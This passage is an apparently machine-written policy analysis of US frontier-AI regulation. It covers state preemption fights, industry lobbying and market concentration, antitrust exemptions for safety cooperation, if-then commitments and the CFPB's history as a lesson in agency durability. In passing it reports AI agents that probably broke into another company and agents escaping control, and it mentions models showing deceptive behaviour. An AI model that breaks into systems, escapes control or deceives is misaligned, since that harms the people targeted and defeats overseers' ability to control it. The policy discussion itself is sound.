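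In exchange, the bill as introduced would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft from the same two sponsors would have preempted state laws for three years. That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for federal rules that would leave state laws in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

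On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline that changed the bargain to "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to this, and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Under the outline, the industry would not get the single national rulebook it has sought since 2025, because developers would still have to follow the strictest state's law.

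The industry's case for a single rulebook is partly about cost. Using the association's own assumptions, CCIA's chief economist estimated in 2025 that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion of extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. At a panel in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, pointed to conflicting state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the data they can use to do it.

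None of the panellists in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) expected a comprehensive law soon. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, did not expect the president to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass one in that time.

### How the companies changed their position

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the following year and argued that Congress should write such rules. Axios (2025) reported in March that the leading companies had moved from asking for regulation to asking for policies that would help them grow and beat China.

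In an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI deliberately used its economic weight to influence state rules. It asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or the European Union's voluntary code (OpenAI, 2025). It reminded Newsom that AI was adding billions to the state's budget and warned that a patchwork of state laws would benefit Chinese companies. Legislators granted only a small part of the request. SB 53 lets the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

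In his July 2026 post, Lehane praised the state laws but warned states against "policy creep" and taking on national security risks. Five days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into the AI company Hugging Face. On 9 September, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) lists common testing, independent assessment, stronger security and incident reporting as the essentials. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds evaluations that a model would have to pass before release.

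OpenAI endorsed four more California bills the same day, and acknowledged that it had previously declined to support some of them. NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* reports that OpenAI had lobbied against some of them. Lehane also listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws OpenAI had supported, although its president had helped fund the super PAC campaign against one of RAISE's authors.

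Critics doubt the company's motives. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, thinks public fear has made it impossible for chief executives to oppose all regulation, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat". Critics close to the White House instead accuse the companies of wanting rules that raise costs for smaller competitors.

The White House critics' charge is the weaker one, because OpenAI asked for rules covering only a handful of well-funded laboratories and wanted startups and most open models left alone. Kak's charge is harder to dismiss. OpenAI endorsed the California bills after they had passed the legislature, and Newsom signed two of them the same day, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting those two and probably changed nothing. It would be more revealing if OpenAI backed the revised FRONTIER Act, with floor preemption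 and an official who can halt a model's development.

Even so, Kak's criticism is about who writes the rules, and a company can help write a useful rule. OpenAI now asks Congress for independent assessment, which was part of SB 1047, a bill OpenAI opposed.

### Party control, incidents and China

Party control probably explains more of the change in American AI rules between 2023 and 2026 than the industry's size does. The 2023 order ended when a Republican president replaced a Democrat, and Democratic governors signed the frontier laws in California and New York. The November elections gave Democrats 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and full control of six more states. More frontier laws in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the industry's growth had caused them.

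But both parties are divided on regulating AI. Fiefia and many Republican governors fought for states' power to regulate it. Among Democrats, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Hochul weakened the RAISE Act. Both govern states that depend heavily on technology companies or finance.

The security incidents of 2026 came too late to explain SB 53 or RAISE, but they help explain OpenAI's reversal. Lehane attributed the company's new endorsements to a recent jump in AI capabilities, and reports of agents escaping control had been in the news all summer. Legislators had introduced SB 813 and AB 1405 in early 2025, so the incidents probably helped these bills pass but did not prompt them.

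Rivalry with China mostly weakens safety rules, because developers and the White House both say that slowing down would help China. But it strengthens rules against Nvidia. After the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, House leaders of both parties support adding restrictions on chip sales to China to the annual defence bill. Appeals to national strength can therefore help or hurt an AI company, depending on what it sells and to whom.

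In 2025 and 2026 the federal government cancelled AI rules while California wrote new ones. The industry's total size cannot explain this difference, because both governments faced the same industry.

### Which predictions held

Bills lost their strictest clauses before they became law, and the federal government passed no binding frontier law as the industry grew, as people who expect governments to lose leverage would predict. But they were wrong that later rules would be weaker throughout. California's SB 53 was weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed but stronger than earlier state law, which had no rules for frontier developers, and Illinois added verification the next year. California, which has more AI companies than any other state, acted first. Its dependence on those companies may have limited how strict its law could be without preventing one altogether.

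The number of state rules grew with the industry, and the companies lost their most visible vote, on the moratorium. Both facts support the view that growth brings regulation. What the rules require is weaker evidence for that view, because disclosure costs a large developer little. Enforcement is also largely untested, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

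Colorado had to replace its broad early AI law before the law had done any good, which gives some support to the case for waiting. But the replacement took two years, and New York amended RAISE before it took effect, so neither law became the rigid early statute that Dickinson fears. His warning about rules becoming hard to change mainly concerns detailed agency rules, and the new laws have produced few of those so far. SB 53 also shows little sign of the advantage he predicts for large firms, since its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

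## Whether a few large firms are easier to regulate than many small ones

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so California has only a handful of companies to watch, which keeps the cost of supervision low. But a handful of companies can also agree quickly on what to lobby for, and a government that relies on one of them may have no good substitute if that company refuses to cooperate.

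### What a regulator gains from having few firms

If an agency has 40 engineers and a thorough inspection of one frontier developer occupies eight of them for a year, the agency can inspect five developers a year. If 50 companies were training comparable models, it would inspect each of them once every ten years. Large companies can also afford compliance staff, and journalists follow them closely.

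A government may not need to inspect developers if it can control something they all buy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that computing power suits this purpose because large data centres are hard to hide, chips can be counted and withheld, and very few companies make them. Nvidia relies on TSMC to manufacture its chips, and TSMC relies on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. An order to any of the three would affect nearly every developer. American export controls already use these choke points against China.

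Smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to control ASML and TSMC. Relying on one supplier also makes a government protective of it. Nvidia may be the most useful company for a regulator to control, but its falling share price helped bring the president to its defence.

### How concentrated the industry is

Competition authorities measure concentration by squaring each company's market share, in percentage points, and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

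Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon had 30 per cent of the cloud market in mid-2025, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. Those shares contribute 1,469 points and smaller companies add little, so the cloud market falls short of the threshold. The market for language models is more concentrated. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of businesses' spending on access to these models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those shares contribute 2,770 points. But OpenAI had about half of this market two years earlier, so the leaders' positions are not secure.

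The index also treats these companies as independent when several are not. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral, and a stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. The AI Now Institute points out that developers depend on the same few cloud companies for the computing power to train and run their models. Even CoreWeave, a newer cloud company, got almost all its business from large technology companies it was trying to compete with, such as Microsoft, when it went public in 2025.

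Open-weight models reduce a regulator's control because no regulator can recall copies that people have already downloaded. In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest for a fraction of the computing cost, and Nvidia's shares fell almost 17 per cent. If good models need fewer chips, regulators gain less by controlling chips.

AI Now doubts that DeepSeek changed much, because the newest models also use a lot of computing power each time they answer, and demand for AI tends to rise as it gets cheaper. It also notes that many people believe DeepSeek trained its model on the output of an OpenAI model. If so, DeepSeek needed a frontier developer to build a model first. Control over chips can therefore limit who trains the next frontier model, but it can't keep people from running the previous one. If open-weight models trail the frontier by nine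 months, a rule that keeps a dangerous hacking ability out of the leading products gives everyone else about nine months to fix their software before open-weight models have that ability.

### Whether mergers increase lobbying

By Olson's reasoning, a more concentrated industry should lobby more. Suppose a law is worth $100 million in total, split equally among five companies, and a campaign for it costs $30 million. No company would pay for the campaign alone to gain $20 million. If two of them merge, the new company would gain $40 million, so it would pay for the campaign alone.

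Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, tested whether this happens, using American companies' records from 1999 to 2017. They treated merging companies as a single unit even before the merger, so combining two lobbying budgets would not by itself count as an increase. One test compared each unit's lobbying spending before and after the merger, allowing for its revenue, industry trends and the election cycle. The other used merger waves, which make companies in an industry more likely to merge for reasons that have little to do with their own politics.

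In both tests, lobbying spending rose after a merger by an average of $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 per cent. The increase was larger when the merging companies were large or in the same industry. Trade associations also spent more as their industries consolidated. The evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

Cowgill and colleagues found little increase in lobbying in the six months before a merger, which suggests that companies were not lobbying more simply to get the merger approved. Executives of merged companies also did not spend more time discussing political risk with investors, as they might if the companies were defending themselves against hostile politicians. These findings make it fairly convincing that mergers increase lobbying spending, but they do not show whether the extra money changed any law.

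*Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023) reached a less worrying conclusion from nearly a million lobbying records covering the same years. The top lobbyists did not account for a larger share of lobbying in more concentrated sectors, and in some models they accounted for a smaller one. When a company's revenue grew, its lobbying grew by a smaller percentage, and this was as true of the leading companies as of the rest. On average, only about 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue were also among the 100 biggest lobbyists.

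The two studies can both be right, because a merged company may lobby more than its parts did while its competitors and trade associations also lobby more, leaving its share of total lobbying unchanged. But both studies rely on lobbying disclosures, and as The Sling argues in reply to McCarty and Shahshahani, much corporate influence never appears in them. For example, the disclosures would not have recorded investors' fears about Nvidia.

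Advocacy groups disagree about whether concentration increases lobbying. ITIF's *Oops It Turns Out Aggressive Antitrust Would Increase Business Lobbying* (2023) claims that mergers reduce lobbying and spin-offs increase it. It also stresses that big companies spend less on lobbying per dollar of revenue. But legislators encounter the total, and a company that spends 0.01 per cent of $100 billion in revenue on lobbying has a $10 million budget, while one that spends 0.05 per cent of $1 billion has $500,000. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Democracy for Sale* found that concentration predicted more lobbying among internet, drug, and oil and gas companies, but those are only three selected industries.

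The clearest evidence that concentration changes laws comes from car dealers. Moshary and Slattery (2024), in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*, found that the industry's lobbying in a state rose by 55 to 70 per cent after a large merger between dealers there. Bills the dealers favoured then became about 7 percentage points more likely to pass. Mergers between dealers on opposite sides of a state border brought no such increase. These mergers also made the company bigger but did not increase its stake in any one state's laws, so concentration seems to have mattered more than size. Dealers mostly lobby through state associations, but these alone had evidently not stopped dealers from leaving others to pay for the lobbying.

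The effect of mergers on AI companies' lobbying looks modest beside the recent growth in their spending. A 35 per cent increase in Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying would be about $740,000, less than the $900,000 that Nvidia added between two quarters of 2026 without a merger of this kind.

### What competing firms tell a regulator

Competition can lead companies to hide one another's risks from a regulator instead of exposing them, according to a model in *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024). The regulator must decide whether to allow a new technology. One company, the incumbent, already sells the product that the technology would replace. The others, the entrants, earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology. The companies know how good or harmful their new products would be, but the regulator does not. The best product takes the whole market.

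An entrant with the best new product asks for approval even if the product is harmful, because it has no existing profits to lose. The regulator therefore learns nothing about safety from the entrant's advice. The incumbent loses its existing profits if a bad technology replaces its product, so it recommends approval only when the new technology is better and it expects to win the new market itself. A cautious regulator can trust that recommendation. But the more companies compete, the less likely the incumbent is to win that market, and the less often it will recommend a good technology.

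Suppose each company's new product has an even chance of being better than the existing one. With *n* companies, the chance that at least one new product is better is 1 − ½ⁿ. Each company is equally likely to have the best new product, so the chance that the incumbent recommends approval is (1 − ½ⁿ)/*n*.

| Number of companies | Chance that some new product is better | Chance that the incumbent recommends approval |
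|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With enough companies, the regulator expects one of the new products to be good and starts approving by default. It then makes the opposite mistake of approving harmful products. If every new product is harmful, the regulator learns this only when the incumbent has the best of them, because then no entrant asks for approval. With ten companies, that happens one time in ten.

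In the model, a cautious regulator can be better off giving the incumbent a monopoly. This makes simply breaking up large companies look less attractive, because a break-up might reduce a company's political power but also remove the one informant with a reason to be honest. Callander and Li prefer milder measures, such as protecting the incumbent from competition for a limited period, so that it has less reason to hide a good technology that would eventually displace it.

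Incumbents do not reliably act in the public interest, however. In the 1930s RCA, which dominated AM radio, told American regulators that FM broadcasts would interfere with existing stations and with television. The regulators restricted FM, and the public waited more than a decade for a better technology. An AI company with a profitable model could likewise warn officials about a competitor's design for purely commercial reasons.

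The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The model includes only claims that the regulator cannot check. If the regulator can test an AI system or send auditors, it does not have to rely on anyone's recommendation. More competitors also make the model's worst outcome less likely, since each might have a good product, but this does not help if all the companies use similar methods and share the same hidden flaw. Callander and Li's warning therefore applies most strongly to governments without inspection powers and to dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

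### Dividing the industry

Callander proposes limiting political power without limiting the industry's size. A company has the most political power when it combines money, many jobs and public sympathy, so he would keep those assets in different companies. For example, model developers and cloud companies have the money, while businesses that build AI into medical or office products may have more employees and a better reputation. He adds that whether governments regulate models or applications will affect how the industry divides.

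He also hopes that officials will learn more from a divided industry, as its members lobby against one another. His own work with Li, which seems to contradict this, concerns a different kind of division. Ten developers that all want approval give officials much the same advice. A hospital software company that bears the cost of a model's errors has different interests from the developer, so officials can learn from its complaints.

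Others want to divide the industry for more conventional reasons. AI Now argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google can profit whichever developer succeeds, because they sell computing power to developers and control the software through which customers reach AI products. Narechania and Sitaraman's *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes borrowing from the law on railways and utilities. A cloud company might have to serve all developers on equal terms or stay out of making models. Google would have to change the most, because it makes chips, runs a cloud service and trains models.

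A government needs a great deal of leverage to break up companies like these, so the proposal is hardest to carry out where it is most needed. Separate companies can also lobby together through a trade association, although the car dealers' experience suggests they will do less of it.

The more serious objection is that developers may race harder when they have more rivals. Suppose thorough testing takes three months. A developer whose nearest rival is six months behind can test its model and still release it first. With ten rivals, at least one is more likely to be less than three months behind. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models such a contest and finds that extra teams can increase the danger of a disaster, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. But the teams in the model choose their own precautions. If a law required three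 months of testing from every domestic developer, testing would not put a careful developer behind its domestic rivals, though it could still put it behind foreign ones.

### When rivals ask permission to cooperate

Companies in a concentrated industry do not necessarily agree on policy. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about chip exports, and rival super PACs have campaigned over AI regulation. In September 2026 the leading developers disagreed about whether they needed permission to work together on safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from conspiring to restrain trade, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's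 *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a limited antitrust exemption that would let companies share information about losing control of AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal their data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, noted that the effort had become more significant as Washington argued over AI safety. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

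Competition officials were sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law was adequate and offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work.

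The officials' argument is strong for warnings about threats. In 2014 the two agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber attacks, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. Under much the same conditions, a developer that discovers its model has tried to escape control could tell its rivals how it happened. The agencies could make this clearer, since the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024.

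A joint slowdown is much harder to judge, because cartels also agree to limit output. If three developers postponed their next models by six months, the public might gain six months of testing, but subscribers would keep paying for the old models and the developers would put off some of their costs. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the companies had acted to protect the public, their profits, or both. One antitrust lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

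Four AI companies could agree to pause development in a few meetings, whereas 50 probably could not, but the four could also use those meetings to shut out newcomers. A government could avoid this problem by ordering the pause itself for every developer above a certain size. The companies would then not need an antitrust exemption, and officials accountable to voters would decide when the pause ended.

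## Giving regulators authority before developers become indispensable

Officials can order every large developer to pause only if a law already gives them that power. No federal law in the United States clearly does so for frontier models, though the FRONTIER Act would. Legislators could therefore settle who may regulate AI, and with what powers, before they settle the rules. A short statute could name an agency, let it demand documents and inspect developers, and state when it may halt a release. The agency could write the detailed tests years later, when people know more.

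Supporters of regulation generally need 60 votes in the Senate to give an agency a new power, but only 41 to stop opponents from taking it away later. If developers' influence grows every year, people who want to restrain them do better to pass a law early and then defend it.

### A new agency or an existing one

Callander would delegate AI regulation to an independent agency. Congress could create one devoted to AI, which would start without old ties to the industry, or take the smaller step of naming an existing agency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce Department, the Justice Department and the states all claim some part of AI policy, so companies and activist groups can "venue shop", taking their case to whichever body is friendliest. A law that put one agency in charge would stop this.

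Callander adds that legislators should think about who will staff the agency. Lawyers would probably look for broken promises, economists for harm to competition, and engineers for dangerous abilities in the models.

Building an agency is slow. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which protects borrowers and bank customers, in July 2010. It opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. An industry that doubled every year would have grown eightfold in those three years.

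### Inspection first

Powers to obtain information are the easiest to grant, because they don't prohibit anything. An agency might run its own tests on a model before release, interview staff in private, and require developers to hand over test results. California and New York already collect some of this information, but Congress has not given any federal body standing power to inspect unreleased models. Inspection would also ease the problem Callander and Li described, in which officials have to rely on advice from companies that want approval.

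Inspectors may find a danger that they have no power to stop. A narrow emergency power, like the suspension order in the FRONTIER Act, would let them stop it without requiring legislators to decide in advance what a safe model looks like.

### Duties that switch on later

Legislators can also pass a law now that takes effect only when a developer reaches a stated size or its models reach a stated capability. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes the capability version, in which a developer whose model has ability X must delay release or further development until protections Y are in place.

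His example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, or "tripwire", is a model that could coach someone with a college education but no specialist training well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably kept such advice from a determined user, and would have to store it so securely that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both would have to stop.

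Testers can't directly check whether a model has reached the tripwire, since that would involve making weapons, so they use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy task is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may be far from it too. A duty that begins when a model passes the easy task therefore leaves a margin of safety.

People who disagree about whether or when AI will gain a dangerous ability can support the same if-then law, because it requires protections only once the ability appears. Those who expect it next year expect protections then, while those who think it will never arrive expect developers to pay for little more than tests.

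Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage. But he did not want companies to police themselves indefinitely. He expected voluntary commitments to give way when large commercial opportunities appeared, and thought policymakers might be able to turn the proven ones into regulations about two years later, in late 2026. He also accepted that early commitments might need an escape clause, letting a company abandon them if a rival without such limits was close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is less necessary in a law, which would bind every domestic rival.

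A useful trigger for halting AI development needs a test that somebody outside the company can run. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, imagines a hypothetical commitment from 2020 to halt development once AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have now done this or come close, so companies should pause. But a company bound by that wording could dispute for years whether a model "looks" deceptive.

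Revenue is much easier to measure, and SB 53 uses it, but a revenue trigger misses a small developer with a dangerous model. Legislators can also raise it later, as Congress did with the asset threshold for stricter bank supervision. A trigger could also be a harm that has already happened, which is the hardest trigger to dispute but also the slowest to take effect. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, describes a group of researchers' proposal for a "blueprint" that matches both new capabilities and demonstrated harms to responses agreed in advance.

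Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit disasters that a government can prevent, and fit poorly where damage builds up through many small incidents.

### Promises made while they are cheap

Companies will promise more while a promise is unlikely to cost them anything. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea by proposing a contract that would bind a developer to donate a meaningful share of its profits if they ever reached an extreme level, such as 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That is now roughly $1.2 trillion a year. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia would earn a little over a fifth of that amount in a year.

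Suppose a company is asked to promise to pay $200 billion if its annual profit reaches $2 trillion. If its directors think the chance of this is 0.1 per cent, the promise has an expected cost of $200 million. At 5 per cent, the expected cost is $10 billion, and the directors will be much less willing to sign.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law allows directors to sign a windfall clause because the expected cost is low and the company may gain goodwill from staff, customers and governments. By the same reasoning, directors would find the promise harder to justify as the windfall became more likely.

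The Windfall Clause shares out money and does nothing for safety, but a developer could sign a similar contract to accept outside inspection once its revenue passed a set figure. Somebody would need the right to sue if the developer refused, and the White House accord of September 2026 includes no such right. Even with that right, the developer would have to keep its promise when it was most powerful, and rivals founded later would not have signed, whereas a statute would cover them automatically.

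### What makes authority last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He found that a reform tends to survive when it creates supporters and leads people to make investments that depend on it. Airline deregulation lasted partly because Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which left the older airlines with no agency to ask for protection. Airlines then rebuilt their routes around hubs, and new low-cost carriers needed open competition to exist. By contrast, Congress gradually undid much of the 1986 tax reform, which had traded lower rates for fewer tax breaks, because the industries that had lost their breaks kept lobbying and few organised groups defended the simpler code.

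An AI regulator could draw support from auditors, from insurers, and from hospitals and banks that want independent proof that a model is safe. Developers that had already paid to comply might also support it, to stop cheaper rivals from avoiding the expense. These developers are also the most likely to capture the regulator. Established airlines liked the Civil Aeronautics Board, so an agency's durability doesn't necessarily mean that it regulates well.

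Patashnik's argument also counts against acting early. Before a technology has hurt many people, there are no victims' groups to defend the agency, and few businesses have built anything that depends on the agency. If the agency prevents a disaster, few of the people it saved will know to defend it.

The political scientist Terry Moe explained in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) why agencies are often weak from the start. In the American system, the side that loses the fight over creating an agency usually keeps enough power to help design it, and has an incentive to make it work badly. When Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, for example, business groups and their allies won a separate commission to hear appeals against inspectors' penalties. The winning side expects to lose a later election, so it also constrains the agency with detailed instructions that its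 opponents cannot easily change, and these make the agency slower.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Callander offers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as a model and asks how different finance would look today if Congress had created it before the abuses of the 2000s. The CFPB's history can't show this, because Congress created it after the crash, while the public was still angry. But its designers expected attacks and planned for them, so it is a good test of what helps a regulator keep its authority.

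They gave the bureau a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. They also kept its funding out of the annual spending bills. National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute* explains that the director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", up to a cap.

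Opponents also shaped the design, much as Moe would predict. The act exempted most car dealers and let a council of other regulators set aside the bureau's rules by a two-thirds vote. In 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would not confirm any director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the budget.

The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president may dismiss the bureau's director at will. In 2024 it rejected payday lenders' challenge to the bureau's funding by seven votes to two. The funding therefore looked safe when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, but he could still dismiss the director, and he did so within two weeks. The new leaders halted work across the agency and tried to lay off about 90 per cent of the staff before courts stepped in, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *AG Wins Court Order Keeping the Consumer Bureau Funded*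 (2026).

In July 2025 Congress also nearly halved the cap on the bureau's funding, in the same budget bill from which the Senate had removed the moratorium on state AI laws. A budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, so the 60-vote hurdle that Callander relies on to protect an agency did not protect the bureau's funding.

In November the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "combined earnings" meant what remained after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was then paying more interest than it earned, so under that interpretation it had no earnings to transfer, and the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, stopped requesting funds. The bureau's designers had protected its funding from a hostile Congress but had assumed that its own director would want the money.

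The bureau did have the kind of supporters Patashnik describes. Its employees' union, community groups and a coalition of states all sued, and the states argued that their own consumer protection relied on the bureau's complaints and data. Three federal judges rejected the administration's reading of the law. The third, in September 2026, also held that refusing to request money violated the separation of powers (Legal 500, *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds*, 2026). In July a judge had approved an agreement with the union that froze mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

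These lawsuits saved the agency, but its supporters could not make it enforce the law as it had before. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published on 1 December 2026, found that the bureau had closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* reports that this case ended in a fine of $1, and that the staff fell from 1,748 to 1,069 between January 2025 and July 2026. The bureau's leaders described the changes as reducing regulatory burden and respecting the limits of the law, and a new administration may legitimately change an agency's priorities.

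The CFPB's retreat followed an election and took weeks rather than years, so it is weak evidence for Callander's view that growing industries wear regulators down, but strong evidence that authority granted early depends on who is in office. The powers remain in the statute, and a president who wanted to could use them from 2029. In the meantime, state officials and private lawyers are taking up the work, according to National Law Review's *The CFPB Has Retreated, But the Consumer Financial Services Protection Enforcement Ecosystem*. The District of Columbia Bar has offered a course on bringing the kinds of cases the bureau abandoned.

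An AI agency could not now copy even the bureau's original design. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The ruling exempts only agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power", as National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) explains, and a body that inspected and fined developers would plainly exercise it. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials must answer to the president so that the president can answer to the people, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). That is a serious democratic argument, but the ruling also means that Congress can no longer use fixed terms to keep a bipartisan AI commission in place after a change of president.

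### Locking in the absence of rules

Entrenchment can preserve a gap in the law as well as an agency. If Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers and imposed no duties of its own, 41 senators could use the filibuster to keep it that way indefinitely.

In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, exempted them from state laws against predatory lending and put much looser federal standards in their place. The economists Marco Di Maggio and Amir Kermani later found that this increased lending in the affected areas before the housing crash, and that house prices and employment then fell more sharply there. Congress gave some of the states' power back in 2010. Because the regulator was able to override state laws without a vote in Congress, the FTC's proposed statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws deserves attention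 even if no preemption bill passes.

Preemption would be less dangerous with an expiry date, because the industry would need a new law to extend it. But Congress made its temporary ban on discriminatory internet taxes permanent. A federal minimum that states can exceed, as in Lori Trahan's outline for the FRONTIER Act, is safer. The 2010 act that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau let states protect consumers more strictly than federal law did, so they could still act when the bureau stopped.

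This is a problem for Callander's proposal to put one agency clearly in charge. A single regulator prevents venue shopping, but if its leaders lose interest, nobody else has the authority to step in. Letting states enforce a federal AI law would bring back some venue shopping, but that seems worth accepting given what happened in 2025.

### Capture, disuse and the wrong regulator

| Design | What it needs now | What it resists | How it fails |
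|---|---|---|---|
| New AI agency | A statute, a budget and years of hiring | Old ties between officials and companies | Its leaders do not want to use it |
| Existing agency named in law | A shorter statute | Venue shopping | It puts its older work first |
| Inspection powers | Technical staff and secure facilities | Companies' advantage in information | Officials find a danger but cannot stop it |
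| Duties that switch on | A trigger that outsiders can test | A fight over new duties once companies are large | The trigger is vague, or legislators raise it |
| Early binding promise | Signatures, and somebody able to sue | The rising price of agreement | Newcomers have not signed, or the company refuses to pay |

Callander accepts that companies may capture the agency. This is a real danger in AI because few people outside the leading developers have built a frontier model, so the agency would have to hire from the companies it oversees. An agency created while the industry is small would at least face weaker lobbying in its first years. Publishing its decisions and letting states and citizens challenge them in court would make quiet favours to companies riskier.

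The CFPB best illustrates the danger that officials will not use their authority. One judge reasoned that the director has a duty to request funding because the statute says the Federal Reserve "shall transfer" what the director finds necessary. But the statute left the number of cases the bureau brings to its leaders. An AI law could therefore require the agency to inspect every covered developer each year and publish the results, and a court could enforce that requirement. Moe's warning applies here, because an agency with a fixed list of inspections has fewer people free to deal with a danger nobody foresaw. For a handful of developers, that seems an acceptable tradeoff.

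Legislators may also choose the wrong regulator. In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety. Critics complained that the two jobs conflicted, but Congress did not separate them until 1974. The Commerce Department, which houses the federal government's AI testing centre, also promotes American exports. Congress could still give the department the powers for now because it has the expertise, and require a review of the choice after five years. The review should decide only which agency holds the powers. If the powers themselves expired, the developers would need only 41 senators to block their renewal.

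## How to track the industry's political power

A five-year review of an AI agency would be more useful if someone had been measuring the industry's influence in the meantime. Most of the information is public, but it is scattered across lobbying filings, county budgets and court records. It covers what companies do to gain influence (inputs), what a government would lose if a company suffered (dependence), and what happens to the rules (outcomes).

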